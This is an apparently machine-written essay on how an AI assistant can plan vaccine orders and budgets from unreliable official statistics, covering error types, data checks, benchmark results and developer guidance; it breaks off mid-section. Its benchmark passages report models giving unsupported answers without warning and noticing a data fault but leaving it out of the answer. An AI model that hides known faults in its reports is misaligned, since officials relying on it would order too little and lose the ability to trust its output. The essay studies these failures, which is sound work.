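# How an AI Assistant Should Plan from Data It Suspects Is Unreliable

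## What the assistant is asked to do and what can be wrong with the data

Planning from unreliable data means choosing what to buy, fund or build when the figures behind the choice may be wrong. Health ministries, farm agencies and tax offices have always had to do this, and some of their staff now give part of the work to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a district health officer uploads a table of reported vaccine doses, with a row for each clinic and a column for each month. The table's last line gives the district's vaccination coverage (the share of target children who received a given dose) as 99 percent. The officer asks the assistant for next year's vaccine order and a budget for outreach, the trips health workers make to villages far from a clinic.

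If the officer had only asked what coverage the table shows, "99 percent" would be a correct answer. But a plan commits money, and underestimating need does more harm than overestimating it. Ordering too much vaccine leaves some vials to expire, while ordering too little leaves clinics without vaccine, and budgeting too little for outreach leaves children unprotected in an outbreak. *Addressing the challenges of estimating the target population* (Karanja-Chege, Agweyu and colleagues, 2025), a study of infant numbers in Kenya, reports that overstated coverage leads a programme to scale back its efforts, and that stock-outs and outbreaks can follow. If the district has more infants than its books show, both halves of the officer's plan err in the more harmful direction, because the order is too small and coverage looks too high to justify outreach.

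The Democratic Republic of the Congo has this problem on a national scale. *Conference Report on the 2025 Annual Review of the Essential Programme* (Mulumba, Mboussou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's immunization programme plans its activities from administrative data, which are compiled from facilities' routine records rather than from a sample survey. For 2025 those records gave 99 percent coverage with the third dose of DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 95 percent with the first measles dose. The World Health Organization and UNICEF had estimated 65 and 55 percent for 2024. The years differ, but a 34-point rise in DTP coverage in one year is hard to believe, and 163 of the country's 519 health zones had a confirmed measles outbreak between January and October 2025. The programme targets 3.9 million surviving infants a year. About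 39,000 of them lack the third DTP dose if coverage is 99 percent, and nearly 1.4 million do if it is 65 percent, so an outreach budget drawn up for the lower number would be far too small for the higher one.

### How governments use such assistants

Public servants already use AI widely. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa. Only 18 percent of them thought that governments were using AI effectively. *Malaysia's civil servants more productive with AI* (The Star, 2025) reports on a World Bank survey of more than 16,500 Malaysian civil servants, which estimated that AI saved them an average of 2.5 hours a day.

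So far, much of the work in poorer countries has been about getting data into and out of official systems. PATH's *Streamlining health data reporting with SnapiForm* (2025) describes a tool that reads paper registers in DR Congo, where health workers type in half a million pages of reports a month. Zambia's statistics agency and the International Growth Centre tested a language model on the job and industry codes in labour surveys, and IGC's *From promise to practice* estimates that it could save about 130 workdays a year. The health data platform DHIS2, used in over 100 countries, lists two apps that let officials query their data in plain language. Ejakhegbe's *Embedding AI Agents in DHIS2* describes AI agents that the non-profit FHI 360 has built into the same platform for data entry and analysis. Staff review the agents' output, and FHI 360 scheduled a pilot in Africa and Asia for early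 2026.

Governments plan to use AI on a larger scale. Mozambique intends to use it to manage public finance under a strategy that runs to 2035 (Whitehead, 2026, *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy*). Rwanda signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that covers health, education and the public sector (Anthropic, 2026).

Few of these projects use a model to produce a complete plan. But an officer who can ask a model what the table shows can also ask it for the order in the same window, and it is hard to tell how many officers already do.

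### Misquoting a good figure and trusting a bad one

*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), contains the best-known test of assistants on official statistics. It examines a different failure, in which general-purpose assistants misreport published figures. According to the procedure quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the testers asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025, using the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's forecasting report. They ran the prompt ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations, and five times with a copy of the report loaded. ChatGPT was right 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate ones and 14 percent with the report loaded. Ten runs cannot give a score of 34 percent, so the percentages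 presumably count individual growth rates rather than whole tables. The test was small and covered only one table, and newer models may well do better.

The IMF's remedy is to have the model turn the question into a structured query, so that the exact published figure comes from the statistical agency's database rather than from the model.

That would not help the district officer. Even a perfect query to the Congolese administrative records would return the 99 percent that the clinics reported, and the outreach budget would still be wrong. In the IMF's test, the statistics were sound but ChatGPT misquoted them. Planning from suspect data is a different problem, because the figures may be wrong even when the assistant copies them correctly.

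### Five kinds of error

Random error differs from record to record and tends to cancel out when many records are added. If one nurse writes 58 instead of 85 in March and another writes 85 instead of 58 in June, the two errors cancel in the total. Routine checks also remove some random errors. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on routine immunization in Sierra Leone* mentions monthly checks by district officers and quarterly checks by national staff, which regularly find data-entry errors.

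Systematic error pushes most records in the same direction, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, every clinic in a district might count the doses it took out of the refrigerator, including those it later threw away.

Adding records shrinks random error relative to the total, but not an overstatement that every record shares. If 100 clinics each give 50 doses a month, the district total is 5,000. Each report might have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 doses, or 20 percent. The combined random error grows only with the square root of the number of records, so the total is typically off by about 10 × √100 = 100 doses, or 2 percent. If every clinic also overstates its doses by 5 percent, that adds 250 doses to the total. With 1,000 clinics, the random error falls to about 0.6 percent of the total, while the overstatement stays at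 5 percent.

Three causes of systematic error deserve names of their own, because a planner has to look for each in a different place.

Omission means that some people or farms were never counted. A settlement that grew up after the last mapping has no row in the table, and a crop survey drawn from an old list of farms misses fields cleared since. eHealth Africa's *How Digital Maps Are Helping Lagos Reach Every Child with Vaccines* describes a ward health officer in Nigeria who knows how easily a campaign can overlook whole settlements. *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs*, a study of polio campaigns in the north of the country, found that the number of children vaccinated came closer to the target where teams had tracked more of the settlements. Omission is hard for an assistant to detect because the uploaded table may contain no trace of it.

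Outdated methods and sources can distort economic figures too. Ghana's reported GDP rose by more than 60 percent in 2010, when statisticians updated theirs. *The State of Development Data* (Prinsloo and Stacy, 2026) attributes three-quarters of the increase to services, which the old framework had undercounted.

An outdated population total was once roughly right but has become less accurate. DR Congo held its last census in 1984, and each year the immunization programme applies a growth rate to the previous year's target. Mulumba and colleagues report that when health workers counted Kinshasa's infants in early 2025, the total rose by 38 percent in the median health zone and by 129 percent in one zone. In a zone with the median increase, a reported coverage of 99 percent would really have been 99 ÷ 1.38, or about 72 percent.

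Old totals can be too high as well as too low. Paraguay's 2022 census found 6.1 million people in its preliminary count, while earlier projections had put the population at 7.5 million, The Rio Times reported. The projected figure was about 22 percent too high. An assistant that routinely raised old population figures would have made a plan for Paraguay worse.

A second source does not always resolve the uncertainty either. Karanja-Chege and colleagues compared the United Nations' projections of infant numbers in Kenya with the number of first DTP doses given, which programmes also use to estimate the number of infants. Between 2003 and 2018 the two differed by 18 percent on average. They advise comparing several sources, but could not recommend any single method to replace projection from the census.

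Deliberate misreporting means that someone enters a figure they know to be false. A polio worker in Pakistan described "fake finger marking" to the Associated Press, in which vaccinators ink an unvaccinated child's finger to mark the child as vaccinated, according to Arab News' *The world nearly beat polio*. The motive is often a target or a payment. In their study of African countries, *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) distinguish governments misreporting to foreign donors, for instance where an aid programme rewards reported vaccination rates, from frontline providers such as schools misleading their own governments. The Center for Global Development estimates that one such aid programme led to a 5 percent overestimate of DTP coverage across 41 African countries.

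That is an average, and individual districts may be far worse. Still, comparing it with the 38 percent in Kinshasa suggests that an honest but outdated population total can damage a plan more than invented doses can.

### Intervals, calibration and hedging

An interval is a range given with a stated probability of containing the true value. If an assistant gives an 80% interval of 4,800 to 5,600 doses, it is assigning an 80% probability to the true number being in that range. Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For intervals, it can be checked with the hit rate, which is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value about 80 times in 100.

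Systematic error ruins calibration without changing how the interval looks. In the earlier example of 100 clinics that overstate their doses by 5 percent, the usual formula allows only for random error and gives an 80% interval of about 128 doses on either side of the reported total. In a typical month that total is 5,250, so the interval runs from about 5,120 to 5,380 and misses the true total of 5,000. Over many months, the interval would contain the true total about 11 percent of the time instead of 80. With 1,000 clinics, the interval would be narrower relative to the total and would almost never contain the true value.

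Hedging, or qualifying an answer, can be useful, but it is excessive when the qualification would not change what the reader does. "These figures may contain inaccuracies" is true of every table the officer uploads and gives no reason to order more or fewer vials. "The infant total comes from a projection that nobody has checked since 1984" might lead the officer to ask for a count. AI developers publish rules on when an assistant should volunteer such doubts, but the assistant has to do some work on the data to know which ones are worth volunteering.

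### Four responses

An assistant that suspects the officer's table has four responses open to it, besides carrying on as if the figures were sound.

- It can flag the fault. A flag is a statement to the user that names a specific fault in the data and says what it does to the plan, for example that the infant total is probably too low and the outreach budget therefore too small.
- It can give a wider interval, one that allows for systematic as well as random error, and choose the size of the order with that range in view.
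- It can use a simpler model, such as the district's average use of vaccine over three years in place of a clinic-by-clinic forecast that the monthly figures are too poor to support.
- It can decline to give a precise number where any single figure would be a guess, and propose steps instead: order six months' supply now, count the infants in a sample of villages, and set the second order by the result.

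A plan for this district might combine these responses by flagging the old census, giving a wide interval for the number of infants, and splitting the order in two so that nobody has to pick the year's total today.

All four still deliver a plan. An assistant that said only that the data were too unreliable to use would not have saved the district from a bad decision. The order is due anyway, and the officer would most likely repeat last year's, which was based on the same count of infants.

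## Checking the data before planning

An assistant can run seven checks on the officer's table before it works out an order or a budget. Five need only the file, and the other two need an outside source or some knowledge of who filled in the table and why.

The assistant should check the file with code instead of reading through the rows. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tables with planted faults. Models that only read the table got almost nothing right once it reached 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Models that could run Python did about as well on large tables as on small ones. Official tables can be much larger than 16,000 tokens. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) collected 178 datasets from government open-data portals, and the tables averaged about 210,000 rows.

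### Five checks inside the file

The first check is for impossible values, such as a negative number of doses, a vaccination dated before the child's birth, vaccination coverage above 100 percent, or a 9999 typed in place of a missing number. Models can write the rules for these checks themselves. Akella, Narayanam and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation*, had one model draft rules for each column of a table and another turn the rules into Python. They then corrupted ten clean tables with typos, blanks, swapped cells and random noise, at three levels of severity. Their system found the errors more accurately than eight older methods in 26 of the 30 trials. Methods that only looked for extreme numbers scored zero or close to it on several of the tables. The system also had to filter out bad rules, such as one requiring every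 latitude to lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279.

A check for impossible values misses any wrong number that looks ordinary. If a nurse writes 85 instead of 58, for example, the check won't flag it.

The assistant should check the totals next. The clinic figures should sum to the district total, the monthly figures should sum to the annual total, and the doses a clinic used plus the doses it has left should equal the doses it received. Suppose the rows sum to 4,700 doses but the total line shows 5,000. Either about six clinics' rows are missing or someone typed the total by hand, and the assistant would order a different number of doses in each case. This check can reveal dropped rows and double counting, but not an overstatement that every clinic shares, because the inflated rows would still match the total.

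Reporting completeness is the share of expected reports that arrived. Suppose only 80 of the district's 100 clinics reported in December, and each gave 50 doses. The table shows 4,000 doses, a fifth less than in November, although the number of children vaccinated may not have changed. Scaling up by 100/80 gives 5,000, but that assumes the missing clinics resemble the others. If each of those is a small post that gave 20 doses, the true total is 4,400. The assistant also has to distinguish blanks from zeros, since a blank usually means no report and a zero means no doses. This check misses any clinic that was never on the list of expected reporters, and it doesn't detect errors in the reports that arrived.

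A series can also be too smooth. If an average of 50 infants come to a clinic each month, independently of one another, the monthly number has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. The chance that all twelve figures in a year fall between 49 and 51 is then about one in two billion. Someone may have copied the previous month's figure forward. Or the clinic may receive 50 doses a month and use them all. In that case the figures are correct, but they measure supply instead of need, so an order based on them would repeat the shortage.

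The assistant should also check sudden jumps in the data. Some are real, as when a campaign week doubles the month's doses. Others come from a change in measurement, as with Ghana's GDP in 2010. The assistant can use the timing of a jump to decide which month to ask about. This check misses gradual drift, such as a population projection that becomes a little less accurate every year.

The fifth check is for heaping, a pile-up of figures on round numbers, which suggests that people estimated instead of counting. About a fifth of figures should end in 0 or 5 by chance. In a file of 1,200 monthly figures that is 240, give or take about 14, so 600 could not be luck. The test needs figures of two digits or more, because the last digits of very small numbers are not evenly spread. Rounding alone does little damage to a plan, because rounding up and rounding down tend to cancel. But where vaccine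 comes in ten-dose vials, heaping on tens may mean that the clinic counted opened vials instead of vaccinated children. Its figures would then include wasted doses every month, which is a systematic error. A careful fabricator avoids round numbers, so the absence of heaping is only weak evidence that the figures are real.

### Two checks from outside the file

An overstatement that every clinic shares can pass all five checks. Comparing the data with another source can reveal it if that source is independent. Two infant totals that both start from the 1984 census will agree with each other whether or not the projection is right.

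In the best-known comparison of this kind, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared countries' reported GDP with the light satellites record at night. Light rises with economic activity, and governments cannot easily fake it. Martinez estimated the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent. If all governments reported accurately, this percentage should not depend on the political system, after allowing for other differences between countries. It was larger in autocracies, and Martinez concludes that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent.

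The overstatement is 35 percent of the growth rate, not 35 percentage points, so true growth of 4 percent would appear as 5.4 percent. After ten such years, reported GDP would be about 14 percent above its true level, and a revenue forecast built on it would be too high by a similar margin. But the 35 percent is an average over many countries and years, so it does not show that a particular autocracy's figure for a particular year is wrong. Light is also a rough guide to output in any single case.

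Finally, the assistant should check who compiled the figure and what they gained from it. An earlier draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) found that the gap between autocracies and democracies widened when the incentive to exaggerate was stronger: in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid. The aid result makes sense because a government that hopes for aid has a reason to look poor.

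Democratic governments also have motives to overstate growth. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used night-time light to look for overstated growth in democracies and found that overstatement tended to precede gains in the government's popularity. An overstatement of around 1 percent was associated with a 0.5 percent increase in the number of people intending to vote for the incumbent.

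Knowing a motive to misreport mainly helps the assistant predict the direction of an error. If a clinic that earns a bonus for each dose misreports, it will report too many doses. But a motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and looking for motives misses honest mistakes, such as the outdated infant totals in Kinshasa.

### What counts as grounds for suspicion

A country's name or income is weak evidence of whether a file is reliable. Poorer countries tend to spend less on statistics, but that does not show which figure is wrong, in which direction, or by how much. For example, old population totals were too low in Kinshasa and too high in Paraguay.

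Official statistics in rich countries can be unreliable too. The United Kingdom takes its official employment and unemployment rates from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews households. As response rates fell, the sample shrank to a low of about 14,000 households in Great Britain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) linked the survey to payroll tax records and found that reweighting it to match them would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, or more than 300,000 people (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). Reweighting would lower the rate at the peak of the pandemic and make little difference throughout 2025. Unemployment would change much less. The ONS describes this as early research and has not revised the official figures.

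So the survey's current level of employment looks usable, but its recent growth does not, because improvements to the survey account for part of it. In figures published in October 2026, the survey's count of employees was up 314,000 over the year while the payroll count was down 92,000, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The two sources define employees somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. The ONS recommends payroll data for measuring changes in employment. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, points out that November's figures also conflicted, with unemployment falling to 4.6 percent while benefit claims rose and payrolls shrank. Someone who forecast income tax receipts from the survey's growth in employees might get even the direction of the change wrong, and the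 table's "United Kingdom" heading does not indicate the problem.

A failed check is much stronger evidence of a faulty table than the country the table came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of tables from poor countries and 15 percent of tables from rich ones contain a fault serious enough to spoil a plan. Suppose also that the rows fail to add up in 60 percent of faulty tables and 5 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 rich-country tables, 90 of the 150 faulty ones fail the check, as do about 43 sound ones. A rich country's table that fails the check therefore has a 68 percent chance of being faulty. For a poor country's table that passes, the chance is 15 percent, but an assistant that judged by country alone would distrust that table more.

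How a figure was produced is better evidence of its reliability than which country it describes. If a country's infant total is projected from a 1984 census, that is strong evidence that the total is unreliable, and it would be just as strong for Denmark as for DR Congo, whereas DR Congo's poverty is only weak evidence. The assistant has grounds to flag a figure when the file fails a check, when an independent source disagrees, or when the figure has a documented weakness like that projection. A motive to misreport is a reason to check a column more closely. The country alone is not grounds for a flag, so the same table should get the same flags whichever country's name is on it.

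### How models do on planted faults

Gu and colleagues built RADAR from 53 questions about real tables that experts had first cleaned, in fields such as health, education and business. The experts then wrote small programs that plant one of five kinds of fault in data the question depends on:

- missing values
- bad values, such as -1 or "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" in the same column
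- inconsistent logic, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts

Each fault affects at most 10 percent of the rows. The program also produces a repaired table, and a model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer from that table. With different table sizes, this gives 2,980 table-question pairs. The main comparison of nine models used 313 of these pairs. Every model received instructions to watch for all five kinds of fault.

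With Python available, four of the models answered these percentages of questions correctly:

| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

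OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered every question about the clean tables, but only 41.1 percent where values contradicted each other. It averaged about 62 percent across the five kinds of fault. Contradictions were also the hardest fault for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, probably because each value looks fine on its own.

These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. RADAR also differs from planning in two ways. It marks slightly inaccurate answers wrong, although an order that is 1 percent too large would do no harm. Its faults also affect at most a tenth of the rows, so the remaining rows show what normal data look like. RADAR has no faults like an outdated census or a 5 percent overstatement in every clinic's figures, which leave no normal rows for comparison.

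*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used RADAR's tables to test finding a fault separately from dealing with it. Reviewers located the relevant faults by hand in 154 cases. Three models, including GPT-5 Mini, then answered from the original table, from a copy with those faults marked, and from a repaired copy. With Python, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones. Marking the faults made a smaller difference, which could have been chance. So most of these models' accuracy loss came at the repair stage, where they had to decide whether to correct a value or drop the row.

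The models were also unreliable at finding the faults. Without code, GPT-5 Mini listed all the faulty rows in 43.9 percent of trials when they were near the top of the table and in 60.6 percent when they were near the bottom. The effect of position was smaller when the models could run Python, which is another reason to run the checks in code.

*AgentCheck* (2026) comes closer to the planner's problem. It gave five AI agents identical faulty responses from their tools, and all five did worst on data that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, because such data arrive without an error message. The best agent overall, running on DeepSeek, scored 29 out of 40 on these faults, and the one running on Llama scored 13. In one scenario, the agents were asked for India's current population and received a figure from the 2011 census, labeled with the year. Three presented that figure as current,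 while the other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure. This is only one scenario, but an assistant that makes the same mistake with an infant total could order too little vaccine.

### When the data cannot support an answer

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models stop when a table no longer contains the answer. The benchmark has 2,340 altered tasks, all checked by human experts. In 1,135 of them, the alteration, such as reordering the rows, leaves the right answer unchanged. In the other 1,205, it makes the question unanswerable by removing something necessary or adding conflicting evidence. Eight models worked on the tasks with Python and other tools.

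The reliability score covers only the unanswerable tasks. A language model acting as judge gives a response 1 point if it refuses or asks for clarification, for the right reason, and gives no result. A response that recognises the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute result gets half a point, and anything else gets 0. The score is the average of these points, as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest with 24.21 percent, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with 14.92 percent. The lowest of the eight models scored 6.04 percent.

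The models scored by far the worst when evidence conflicted. Across all the models, the score was 0.46 percent in those cases, compared with 16.49 percent where information was missing. One task asked for the total number of range hoods in a ledger. The altered ledger lists the same model and barcode range twice, once with 43 units and once with 25, so the true total is either 1,151 or 1,133. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 added both entries and answered 1,176.

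Shi and colleagues also sorted the zero-score responses on one of their two datasets by how the model failed. Of these, 74.8 percent were silent, meaning the model gave an unsupported answer with no warning. In the rest, the model noticed the problem and overrode it, ran out of steps, or produced nothing usable. Sometimes a model noticed a fault while working but left it out of the answer. Qwen3.6-27B, asked to count the people who appear in both of two lists, noticed that one file was missing and answered "0". An assistant that treats a missing clinic report as zero doses makes the same mistake.

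Models also made mistakes on the tasks that were still answerable. The most damaging change for every model was appending rows that were not observations, such as summaries or samples, even though a label in the table identified them. For example, if a clinic table ends with a district total, summing the whole column would double the vaccine order.

A planner has good reason to object to the reliability score. The officer has to place an order, and for the range hoods the most useful reply would be "1,133 or 1,151, depending on which entry is right". That reply identifies the fault and shows that it hardly matters, because the totals differ by less than 2 percent. TrustDABench would probably give it half a point, while a reply that only asked for clarification would get a full point. The half-point category also includes much worse replies, in which the model detects that a column is missing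 and makes up a substitute.

The models do poorly even if the objection is right. Counting every half-point response in full would raise GPT-5.5's average from 24 to about 32 percent. The best of the eight models still gave no valid warning in roughly two-thirds of the unanswerable tasks.

### Lack of ability, or not being asked

Models may miss faults in data because they cannot recognise them or because the request does not prompt them to check. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, built DiscRun-Bench to distinguish these two causes. It has 33 tasks on ten groups of datasets, including the World Bank's development indicators. Some prompts name a hazard in the data, and others leave the model to find it. The benchmark scores the correctness of the prepared data separately from the stated caveats, so a model can get the numbers right and still lose credit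 for not mentioning a gap in them.

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, without and then with a four-step routine. In the routine, the model plans the task and its likely hazards, does the work, checks its answer, and retries if the check fails. With the routine, the share of relevant caveats it stated rose from about 0.74 to 0.90. For hazards the prompt had not named, the share rose from 0.57 to 0.74. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, stated 0.85 of the relevant caveats without the routine.

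Haiku's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attributed gains of 0.103 to planning, 0.087 to more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers, and only 0.011 to self-critique and retrying afterwards, partly offset by losses on some tasks. So it seems better to ask about hazards before the work than to ask for a review at the end.

These results suggest that Haiku could recognise many of the hazards it had been leaving out. But the routine did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Capable models also missed some hazards. On their own, Haiku and Sonnet almost always mentioned that units needed converting, but Haiku missed all 18 cases in which the data did not match the supplied documentation, and Sonnet missed 18 of 19. The caveat rate counts the real hazards a model states but does not penalise imaginary ones, so a model could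 score well by attaching the same long list of warnings to every table, which the officer would learn to skip.

The RADAR results point more towards a lack of ability. The instructions listed all five kinds of fault, and models still failed on many of the tables. Zhang and colleagues even marked the faulty cells, but this had little effect. Shi and colleagues report that warning models about possible faults raised their reliability scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but that the scores remained low.

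I think both explanations are probably partly right. Asking gets a capable model to look for faults and mention them, but helps it much less with repairing them. This weakness in repair matters less for planning than RADAR's scores suggest, because an assistant can flag a doubtful figure and plan around it without recovering the exact value.

TrustDABench and DiscRun-Bench together support only the fairly narrow conclusion that models often build on faulty data without comment, and that at least one small model comments much more often when its routine makes it consider hazards first. The figures of 24 percent and 0.74 do not conflict, because TrustDABench reserves full credit for refusals, while DiscRun-Bench gives credit for a caveat next to an answer and names the hazard in many of its prompts. Neither benchmark requires models to produce a plan. The benchmarks also leave open whether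 considering hazards first would help with conflicting evidence, where TrustDABench's models did worst, because Chen and Arifuzzaman tested their routine only on their own tasks.

The assistant can, however, use code to find conflicts instead of relying on noticing them. A few lines can list every clinic and month with more than one value, and similar code would have found the two range-hood entries. Code can also compare rows with totals, count missing reports and tally last digits. It is probably safest to run these checks on every table before the model starts planning, and to give the model the list of failures along with the officer's request.

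## Deciding whether a doubt should change the answer

In a real table, the seven checks will usually turn up several faults, most of which won't affect the plan. For example, a few clinics may have rounded their figures, one may have skipped a month, and the infant total may come from an old census. If the assistant lists every fault, the officer has to work out which ones affect the vaccine order, but if it lists none, the officer may order too little. AI developers have published general rules for this, but the assistant still has to judge how much each doubt matters.

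### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The words "or should" cover an officer who would rather not hear that 99 percent is wrong. The assistant should be more explicit when it is less certain and when a mistake would do more harm.

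OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, but the ranking doesn't give the size of either effect. If the two effects are equal, hedging is worthwhile only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If hedging improves a wrong answer ten times as much as it worsens a right one, it is worthwhile once the chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

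The ranking puts "no answer" above a hedged wrong answer, which fits planning poorly because an officer who gets no plan still has to order something. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. It should look for missing facts in files or on the web before asking the user.

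The assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary words and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone asks for them. For uncertain quantities it should use round numbers, and it may give a range. In one of OpenAI's examples, about the population of Paraguay, the approved answer after a web search is approximately 6,972,807, from a website's elaboration of United Nations data. OpenAI marks the 2022 census count of 6,109,644 as a mistake because it is probably out of date. The newer figure is not necessarily better for planning, because it is an estimate and the older one is a count, although a census can miss people. The two differ by 14 percent, and the assistant would do better to check whether that difference changes the plan than to pick one figure and give it to seven digits.

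OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A request to plan from 99 percent coverage arguably rests on an unsupported premise. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

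The October revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance, possibly including the default against percentages. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 provisions are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

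Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), rejects "hedge-everything" help and says excessive caution has real downsides. It says Claude should be calibrated even when the evidence conflicts with an official body's position, volunteer information the user would want, and leave out needless caveats.

Both companies give advice about software bugs that also applies to data. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Askell and colleagues want it to point out any others it notices, but not necessarily fix them, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. The officer who asks for an order likewise wants children vaccinated, so the assistant should mention a doubtful infant total without silently replacing it. OpenAI gives similar advice for chats, but says that when other software will use the output, the model should make the requested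 change without comment. A ministry that builds a model into its ordering system should therefore include a field where the model can flag doubts, or the officer may never see them.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) built tests to measure how closely they do.

### Why a plan often needs a probability

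The default of avoiding percentages suits conversation better than planning. Suppose the assistant tells the officer that the district needs "around 5,200 doses, perhaps 4,800 to 5,600". The officer can't tell whether the true number will fall outside that range one year in two or one year in twenty, and the two cases call for different reserve stocks.

The default still has some merit, because a model that attaches "80 percent" to a hunch makes it seem better supported than it is. This is less of a concern when the assistant calculates the interval from past errors and shows the calculation.

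OpenAI's advice on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context can override a guideline, whereas only an explicit instruction can override stronger defaults. The sentence on percentages does mention an explicit request, so the two provisions are somewhat inconsistent. But a request for an order with a safety stock is arguably also a request for a probability, because nobody can size the stock without one. The assistant could put the interval in the plan's table and use ordinary words in the summary.

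### The threshold test

A decision threshold is the value of a figure at which the best plan changes. Suppose a district's cold store for vaccine holds 50,000 doses, so the district needs a second store if it needs more doses than that. The table lists next year's need as 38,000 doses, and the assistant judges from its checks that this could be wrong by 20 percent either way. One store is enough across the whole range, from 30,400 to 45,600 doses, so the assistant doesn't need to flag the doubt prominently. If the listed need were 46,000, the range would be 36,800 to 55,200. That range includes 50,000, so the assistant should tell the officer about the doubt before the officer decides whether to add a second store.

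When the right range is hard to choose, the assistant can also work out how large an error would change the answer, then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. For one store to be too small, the true need would have to exceed a reported 38,000 by 32 percent, but a reported 46,000 by only 9 percent. If the need comes from an infant total projected from the 1984 census, 32 percent is plausible, because Kinshasa's count raised the total by 38 percent in the median health zone. The assistant should then flag the reported 38,000 after all. A 20 percent range better suits a source like Kenya's infant numbers, where two methods differed by 18 percent on average.

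The same doubt can matter to one part of a plan and not to another. For example, a district might report that it needs 30,000 doses and has 99 percent coverage, in a country that pays for extra outreach wherever coverage is below 80 percent. If the district has 38 percent more infants than its records show, it needs 41,400 doses and its true coverage is about 72 percent. It still needs only one vaccine store, but it now qualifies for the outreach money. The assistant should therefore flag the doubt next to the outreach budget, but it doesn't need to do so for the decision about the store.

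The test is safe only if the range covers nearly all plausible values. If plus or minus 20 percent is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that the true need is above 50,000 when the reported figure is 38,000. If it is only an 80% interval, the chance is about 2 percent, which may be too high to ignore when an overflow is expensive.

The size of an order also has no single threshold, because each additional infant adds doses. On a strict reading, even a 1 percent doubt would change the plan. In both situations the assistant needs to know how much harm the error would do.

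### The cost rule for flags

Let p be the chance that the fault changes the plan, L the loss the officer avoids by learning of it in time, and c the effort of reading the flag and checking the figure, measured in the same units as L. The assistant should flag the fault when p × L, the expected loss without a flag, is greater than c.

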